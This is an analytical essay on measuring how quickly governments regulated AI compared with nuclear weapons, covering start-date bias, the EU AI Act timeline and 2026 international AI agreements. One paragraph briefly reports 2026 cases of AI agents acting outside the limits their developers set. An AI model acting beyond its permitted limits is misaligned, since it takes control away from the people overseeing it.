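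Others expect less from a crisis. Garton Ash calls even the Chatham House view too optimistic, and fears that competition between companies and between the United States and China would prevent a common response to an AI Hiroshima. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. In the model, each competitor compares the value of leading the race with the value of following. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so learning that it would be worse than expected lowers the value of both positions by the same amount and leaves the advantage of leading unchanged. A competitor who trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. The race slows only if the disaster changes what competitors stand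 to gain or lose, for example because governments make developers liable for the damage.

The model's result depends particularly on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that both sides suffer equally from a disaster. A disaster that hurt only the developer responsible would not cancel out in this way. But the nuclear record gives the model some support. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet programme and prompted Britain to restart its own, in the same months that both countries were discussing international control. Governance and the arms race both sped up after Hiroshima, but measuring the time until an institution is founded captures only the faster governance.

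DeLeo and colleagues also warn that many disasters change very little. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution in 1990, but school shootings in the United States seldom lead to a change in policy, despite the enormous attention they draw. On contested issues, opponents of a proposal use the attention to promote their own explanation of the problem. AI is probably such an issue, so a first mass harm might not lead to any new rules.

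Some incidents in 2026 might already qualify as a start date. Garton Ash describes cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acted outside the limits their developers had set. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports a near miss between nuclear powers.

Whether these events count depends partly on how "incident" is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. Recent laws tend to use narrower categories tied to actual harm. The events of 2026 are certainly incidents under the database's definition, but they are far from the first, because the database was already collecting reports by 2021. A near miss would not qualify under a definition that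 requires mass harm.

Anyone who starts the AI count at a near miss should also start the nuclear count at one. That would rule out Hiroshima and require searching the wartime records for an accident or a close call that officials knew about. Biddle complains that hardly anyone seems to care about the event he describes, which makes it a poor match for Hiroshima and a weak start date for measuring how governments respond to public pressure. The 2026 incidents also came after the British institute and the UN panel, so they could only serve as a start date for laws and treaties that do not exist yet.

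### Choosing ChatGPT because governments reacted to it

People often prefer ChatGPT's release as the start date because governments began to pay attention to AI then, and there is good evidence for this. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after the release, mainly because members were talking about ethics and regulation. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* reports that Australian officials sent their minister a briefing marked "Urgent" in February 2023, asking for a rapid response.

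However, this reasoning is circular as a way to measure speed. It excludes events that governments did not respond to, which are the ones that would have shown them being slow.

The interval can look short even if governments are not responding to anything. Suppose companies release a notable AI system every four months, and a parliament passes an AI law on a random day. Measured from the most recent release, the law will appear to have taken two months on average. If companies begin releasing one every two months, the average drops to one month, and the parliament seems twice as fast without having done anything differently. AI companies released several well-known systems in the year before the British institute opened, so there was always a recent one to count from.

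Choosing a start date by the official response is circular, and it leaves out GPT-3, which drew little official response. GPT-3 may not have been important enough to be a start date, or governments may have missed its importance, in which case it belongs in the comparison as evidence of delay. The weak response is consistent with both explanations, so only the content of the GPT-3 paper and the discussion among experts at the time can help decide between them.

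The evidence that ChatGPT changed what governments did is also more mixed than the rise in speeches suggests. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who examined the stories that members of the European Parliament told about AI in parliamentary documents between 2020 and 2024. These stories barely changed after ChatGPT. Throughout the period, members expressed confidence that governments could control AI and called for coordinated rules.

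This is compatible with the findings of Suter and colleagues, whose study also covers the European Parliament, because members could have talked about AI far more often while saying much the same things. But it suggests that the EU's AI Act was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT.

DeLeo and colleagues offer a way to avoid this circularity. Birkland called focusing events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how influential an event will be. His definition depends on features observable at the time, such as how sudden the event is and who knows about it, and leaves open whether any policy will follow. A start date chosen this way may be followed by a slow response or none.

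ChatGPT can partly pass this test. Its user numbers were public within days and do not depend on government action, so they are a sound reason to treat it as the start of public awareness. The surge in parliamentary speeches does not justify that choice well, because the speeches were part of the response.

It also helps to choose the governments before looking at how they reacted. Britain had a testing institute within eleven months of ChatGPT's release. Australia's government had its urgent briefing within three months, but according to Capital Brief it was still working out how to regulate AI eight months after the release. Someone who measures from ChatGPT's release to the British institute has chosen both an event that provoked a reaction and one of the governments that reacted fastest.

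## Rules made before the start date and agreements not yet reached

Even a reasonable pair of start dates, such as Hiroshima and the release of ChatGPT, can mislead. Governments began some of their work on both technologies before those dates, so counting from them makes everything governments produced look like a response to those events. AI also lacks the kinds of institution that took longest to create for nuclear technology, so a list of today's AI institutions includes only the kinds that can be set up quickly.

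### Lead time in cancer screening

Cancer researchers usually measure survival from diagnosis to death, which can make a screening programme look better than it is. Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer in 2020, after noticing symptoms, and dies three years later. If a screening test had found the tumour four years earlier and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died in 2023, but his recorded survival would have been seven years. Among patients like him, screening would raise the five-year survival rate from zero to 100 per cent without extending anyone's life. Researchers call this lead-time bias, and the lead time here is the four years between the two possible diagnoses.

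In a comparison of governments, the start date corresponds to a patient's diagnosis and the end point to the patient's death. Diagnosing a disease earlier makes survival look longer even if the patient dies on the same day. Similarly, choosing a later start date makes a government look quicker even though it reaches the end point on the same day.

Medical researchers avoid the bias by offering screening to a random half of a large group, following everyone from the same day and comparing how many in each half die of the cancer. Nobody can run such a trial on governments, because it would require knowing when the EU would have passed its AI law if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

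### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days after ChatGPT's release. But the European Commission had proposed it on 21 April 2021, 588 days before the release. The law took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force, and almost half of them had passed before ChatGPT was released.

| Date | Step | Days since ChatGPT | Days since the proposal |
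|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | −588 | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states agree on a common position | 6 | 594 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | 373 | 961 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 610 | 1,198 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 795 | 1,383 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 976 | 1,564 |
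| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties are due to apply | 1,828 | 2,416 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into products are due to apply | 2,072 | 2,660 |

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use, and the final law added a separate chapter for them. Developers must document how they built these models and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

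That chapter is the part of the Act most plausibly seen as a response to ChatGPT, but the common position that member states agreed on 6 December 2022 already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so officials could hardly have written those provisions in response to it.

ChatGPT did affect the later negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for the underlying models, and that November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for them, which put the whole deal in doubt. The release of ChatGPT may have delayed the Act by giving negotiators something new to disagree about. If so, people who count from that release are measuring the speed of governments' response by a law that the release delayed.

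Counting from the proposal does not fully solve the problem, because the Commission had already published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and had consulted experts before that. A law may not have a single starting point, even one that is hard to identify.

The date of entry into force can also make the Act look more complete than it was. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act's obligations have taken effect in stages since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview dates the first eight bans to February 2025. The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies wanted more time partly because many of the technical standards they would have to follow did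 not exist yet. Most of the high-risk duties will now apply five years and two days after ChatGPT's release, about three times the 610 days between the release and the Act's entry into force.

The postponement took 250 days from proposal to taking effect, about a fifth of the time the AI Act had needed. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57 in June, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained the EU time. This is a little harsh, since the same law gave the EU's AI Office wider powers and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. But counting the Omnibus as another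 AI law passed quickly would mean treating a delay as progress.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the earliest international standard on AI in May 2019, well before ChatGPT's release. The standard is a non-binding recommendation that sets out principles for trustworthy AI. Counted from ChatGPT's release, its response time would be minus 1,288 days, which is meaningless, so a comparison that starts in 2022 has to leave it out. But the OECD revised the recommendation in 2024, according to a survey of AI agreements by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The same comparison could include the revision and present it as new.

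### Nuclear control before Hiroshima

Counts that start at Hiroshima also leave out earlier work. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, almost two years before the bombing. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. These were international rules on nuclear weapons, although their purpose was to protect a secret between two allies.

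In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek a wider agreement by telling the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready. He thought Stalin would never trust an offer of joint control that came afterwards. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when he met Bohr in August, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea and agreed to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

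On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, a committee of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck finished a report for the US government. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control less likely. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later, a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised that it could see no acceptable alternative to military use.

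Starting the count at Hiroshima therefore leaves out refusals like these, as well as preparation like the wartime draft bill. The IAEA was established thirteen years after Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and for the first fifteen months of that period only a small circle of people knew that there was a choice to make.

### Correcting both intervals

Lead time affects the two technologies by similar amounts in one comparison and by very different amounts in another.

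The American Atomic Energy Act took 360 days counting from Hiroshima, or about 760 if work on it began with the planning of July 1944. Counting the EU's AI Act from its proposal lengthens its interval from 610 days to 1,198. Because both intervals roughly double, the ratio of the nuclear interval to the AI one rises only from 0.59 to 0.63, and the nuclear law still took less time.

The British AI Safety Institute involved much less advance preparation. Even its taskforce was formed after ChatGPT's release, and there seems to have been no draft plan for such a body in 2022. Correcting the nuclear interval for lead time while leaving the British one at 337 days raises the ratio between them from 1.07 to about 2.3. Ignoring lead time before Hiroshima had made the American response look almost as fast as the British response to ChatGPT.

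One could instead count from the first formal bill to the finished law. President Truman backed the May–Johnson bill on 3 October 1945 and signed its replacement 302 days later. The EU took 1,198 days, about four times as long. Some of that difference has nothing to do with AI, because Congress in 1946 did not have to negotiate with 27 national governments. This measure also leaves out the time before anyone introduced a bill, so a government that ignores a technology for ten years and then legislates in a hurry looks fast. The easiest way to deal with lead time is to give both the date of the event and the date work started.

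### Waits that have not ended

Four years after ChatGPT, AI has no counterpart to the IAEA's inspections or to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The time from AI's start date to each counterpart is an **unfinished interval**, meaning only its minimum length is known.

Medical researchers also face this problem. When a five-year trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that each survived at least as long as the trial followed them. Statisticians call such records right-censored. Excluding these patients would make the average survival time too short, because everyone remaining in the calculation would have died within five years.

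The list of AI institutions has the same defect. By 6 December 2026, 1,467 days had passed since ChatGPT's release, so any institution created between those dates must have arrived within 1,467 days. An AI body that arrives twelve years after the release cannot appear on the list until 2034. The nuclear list covers eighty years, so it includes the IAEA, which took almost twelve years from Hiroshima, and the treaty, which took more than twenty-four.

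The effect is large even with only a few institutions. The AI list here has two entries, the British institute at 337 days and the UN's scientific panel at 1,000 days, which average about 669 days. The four nuclear end points, counted from Hiroshima, average 3,471 days. On these figures, AI governance looks about five times as fast.

A fairer comparison gives nuclear governance the same amount of time as AI governance. In the first 1,467 days after Hiroshima, governments created the UN Atomic Energy Commission after 171 days and passed the American Act after 360. The average is about 266 days, so AI governance took two and a half times as long. Someone doing this calculation in the summer of 1949 would have concluded that nuclear governance was extremely quick, because the IAEA and the treaty, which raise the average, did not exist yet.

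An unfinished interval still sets an upper limit on the speed ratio. The IAEA came into existence 4,375 days after Hiroshima. If an AI inspectorate had opened on 6 December 2026, the ratio measured from ChatGPT's release would have been 2.98, so it can no longer exceed that. The limit falls every day and will reach 1 on 22 November 2034. If AI has no inspectorate by then, it will have been slower to get one than nuclear technology was, measured from these start dates. The same calculation for the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a deadline in June 2047.

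An earlier AI start date brings the deadlines forward. If we count from Hiroshima for nuclear governance and from AlexNet for AI, the deadline for matching the IAEA passed in September 2024. The ratio of the nuclear wait to the AI wait can now be at most 0.84, so AI governance is already slower on this comparison, even though nobody knows how long an AI equivalent will take.

States may also never agree to let inspectors into AI companies. Lists of nuclear institutions usually leave out proposals that were never carried out, such as the Atomic Development Authority that American advisers proposed in March 1946. These lists therefore make nuclear governance look faster than it was, which partly offsets the advantage AI governance gets when comparisons leave out the agreements it has not yet reached.

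### Equivalent dates

Another way to deal with an unfinished interval is to ask how far nuclear governance had come when nuclear technology was as old as AI is now. The **equivalent date** is the day on which it reached that age:

equivalent date = nuclear start date + (today − AI start date)

With Hiroshima and ChatGPT as the starting points, 6 December 2026 corresponds to 12 August 1949, which is 1,467 days after 6 August 1945. The twelve pairs of start dates give the following equivalents for 6 December 2026.

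| Nuclear start date | AlexNet | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | 7 October 1953 | 9 February 1946 | 8 August 1943 | 26 April 1943 |
| Chicago pile | 6 February 1957 | 11 June 1949 | 8 December 1946 | 26 August 1946 |
| Hiroshima | 12 October 1959 | 14 February 1952 | 12 August 1949 | 30 April 1949 |

The equivalent nuclear dates span sixteen and a half years. If the start dates are the letter and ChatGPT, the equivalent date is in the middle of the war, eleven days before the Quebec Agreement. No public institution for nuclear technology existed anywhere then, so AI governance is far ahead. If the start dates are Hiroshima and AlexNet, the equivalent date is October 1959, when the IAEA was two years old, so AI should already have an international agency with the right to inspect.

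The IAEA existed on only one of the twelve dates, the one for Hiroshima and AlexNet, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed on none of them. It is therefore too early to call AI governance slow for lacking such a treaty under any of the pairs, or for lacking an inspection agency under eleven of them.

In August 1949, the US atomic energy law was three years old. The UN's atomic commission had been inactive since July, after more than three years of argument. The IAEA was founded almost eight years later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect more than twenty years later. AI governance at the same age has more institutions in more countries, but none is as powerful as the US Atomic Energy Commission was, and its UN panel is only fifteen months old.

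The first Soviet nuclear test took place seventeen days later, on 29 August 1949. That interval is no basis for predicting an equivalent AI event on 23 December 2026. Even people at the time could not predict the nuclear timetable: in July 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The test mattered because it ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, whereas companies in both the United States and China already build advanced AI models.

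An equivalent date helps compare what governments had done by the time each technology reached a given age. It gives no reason to think that the next eight years of AI will resemble the eight years after August 1949.

### International agreements in December 2026

None of the international measures on AI that governments had adopted or proposed by early December 2026 would end the count for an inspectorate or for a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

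| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it lacks as an end point |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; most high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Applies only to AI on the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; too few ratifications | No inspections or limits on who may build advanced AI |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session in July 2026, next in May 2027 | A forum for discussion, with no treaty planned |
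| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members; three must ratify | No power to inspect; few Western members |
| Manchester Compact | A British aim for 2027 | No agreed text |

The EU's AI Act comes closest in its powers, because the AI Office can examine general-purpose models and fine their developers. Its nearest nuclear parallel is Euratom, a European body that has had its own nuclear inspectors for more than sixty years, alongside the IAEA's. A count of the years until binding regional law could fairly end with the Act, but other countries have given the AI Office no authority over what companies do outside the European market.

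The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The Council of Europe says the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and that was still the only ratification listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry in late October. Twenty other signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, had not ratified it. A signed treaty can go decades without taking effect, as the treaty banning all nuclear tests has since it opened for signature in 1996.

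The UN scientific panel's companion body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first forum with a General Assembly mandate where all governments can discuss AI governance, but finds little common ground in their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted rules grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Delegates said little about where states might deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They agreed most readily on wider access to the technology.

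Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for a global governance system. Magliveras does not see how these UN initiatives could lead to binding law and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The UN's atomic commission also failed, but by the end of its first year it had voted on a detailed plan for inspections and punishments.

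China's proposal is further along as an organization. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The total had reached 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

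The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The IAEA's statute needed eighteen, including three from a list of five leading nuclear countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Shanghai body could legally exist within months if it gets two more ratifications. If that happened by the end of April 2027, someone could report that AI had got its own IAEA in about 1,600 days, 2.7 times as fast as nuclear technology did.

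That claim would be wrong because the two bodies have different jobs. According to Magliveras, the new Shanghai organization will match AI suppliers with countries that want AI, coordinate technical standards and help members build their skills. It covers only civilian AI, and none of its listed functions is inspection. The IAEA inspected very little in its first years, but its statute gave it the power to apply safeguards from the start. Magliveras thinks the Shanghai organization could eventually produce binding rules without a further treaty. To resemble nuclear controls, those rules would have to apply to the leading American developers, and the United States is not a member.

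The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and AI should benefit the public. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a delay at the G20 could also delay British legislation.

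*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit is due in November 2027 and that Burnham conceded the world could not wait that long to act. If ChatGPT's release is matched to Hiroshima, the summit would fall at the equivalent of summer 1950. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which are not legally binding, so their approval alone would not end either count. The guardrail on independent checks matters most here, because it would end the wait for an AI counterpart to the IAEA if it led to a permanent international body whose staff had a legal right to examine advanced models in the countries that build them.
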